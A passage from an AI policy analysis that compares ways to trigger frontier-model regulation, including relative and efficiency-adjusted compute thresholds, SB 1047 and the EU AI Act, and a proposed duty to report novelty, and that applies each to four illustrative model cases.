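A legislature that wants to keep compute as the trigger could use a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold would keep growing. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the steadier number much easier to manage.

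However, a relative threshold rises as the largest runs grow. If they grow fourfold a year, so does the threshold, while at the eight-month halving time, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third. After a year, matching the performance of a model exactly at today's threshold would therefore take about one-eleventh of the compute at the new threshold. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to study the newest dangers at the frontier, but it is a bad way to monitor a known danger, such as a fixed level of hacking skill.

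A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute also depends on the least efficient developer. If David Sacks is right that the largest runs now take about 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, the same as the American one, and would miss the same Claude models.

The other version lowers the threshold as algorithms improve. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, originally did something like this. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered any model trained with 10^26 FLOP and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later replaced the second test with a requirement that the compute also cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the bill in exactly the cases where efficiency matters.

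Converting the original wording into a number shows why they may have found it hard to apply. Thirty months after mid-2024, the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on the rate of progress:

| Halving time | Equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is about fourteen times the lowest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, is above two of the three. An average rate would also miss a sudden improvement by one developer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that adding reasoning-training compute to pre-training compute could give a steadily worse guide to capability. A good adjustment would therefore have to weight the two differently.

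A regulator can deal with the uncertainty by publishing one figure each year, even if it is only roughly right, so that developers can at least tell whether they are covered. The EU can do this because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. It worries that the various definitions of a frontier model will diverge, and it wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, develop a single definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time.

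### A duty to report novelty

Every trigger so far relies on a measure chosen in advance. A duty to report novelty would require developers to tell the regulator about changes that the measure might miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to proposing such a duty. Under their proposal, large developers would report at regular intervals whether they had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models. Between reports, they might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the developer called the change a new model, a new system around an old one, or a new form of training or algorithm.

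This avoids having to define a new model, but "major" and "substantial" still need definitions. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's series uses changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A rule could likewise define novelty by its effects for each kind of change. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| What is new | Possible test | Developer must report | Developer need not report |
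|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture or training method | Reaches an earlier model's performance with less than a fifth of the compute | A change like the transformer, worth about 77-fold | Mixture-of-experts, worth about twofold |
| Modality or field of use | Earlier safety tests don't cover the harm it could do | Connecting a language model to protein-design tools | Teaching a robot to play a toy piano |
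| Measured capability | Score on a fixed test rises by more than 10 points, by any method | GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 | A rise of two points after a routine update |

Developers will object that an unusual architecture is among their most valuable secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar concern about regulating algorithms directly, because a published list of dangerous ones could help a foreign adversary. But a developer's first notice need only state that a new method reached a certain performance with a certain amount of compute. If the gain was large enough to justify a review, the regulator could ask for the details in confidence.

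A harder problem is that the duty depends on the developer measuring the gain and reporting it honestly. A company that never compares its new architecture with its old one has nothing to report. Requiring a simple comparison at release, on the same tests and with the same reasoning budget, would partly solve this. Protecting employees who report concealment would help with dishonesty.

The Carnegie version would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion, so it would not cover a small firm with a new design. A legislature could reasonably set a much lower spending threshold for this duty alone. A one-page notice costs a start-up very little, and it would have to send one only if its new method was several times better than the old one, which is rare.

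### Four cases

The table applies each trigger to four cases. The first is an efficient general model resembling DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. The second is a biological model resembling Evo 2. The third is a scaffold that makes an old model, below the compute threshold, much more capable. The fourth is a general model from a small firm, whose new architecture lets it match a 10^26 FLOP model using 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

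| Trigger | Efficient general model | Biological model | New scaffold on an old model | Small novel architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Designation under the EU AI Act | Caught if officials notice it | Doubtful, since it may not count as general-purpose | Caught if officials reconsider the old model | Caught if officials notice it |
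| General capability tests | Caught | Missed without biological tests | Caught only if somebody tests again with the scaffold | Caught if the firm has to take the screening test |
| Reach | Caught only if it becomes popular | Missed, as it has few users | Caught only if the old model is popular | Missed at release |
| Developer spends over $1 billion | Depends on the developer | Usually missed | Caught if a large developer builds it; missed if an outsider does | Missed |
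| Tenth of the largest training run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 10^26 FLOP adjusted for average efficiency gains since 2024 | Missed at the central estimate | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Duty to report novelty | Caught if the efficiency gain is large enough | Caught if the duty covers specialised models | Caught if the developer builds it and measures the gain | Caught if the duty covers small firms |
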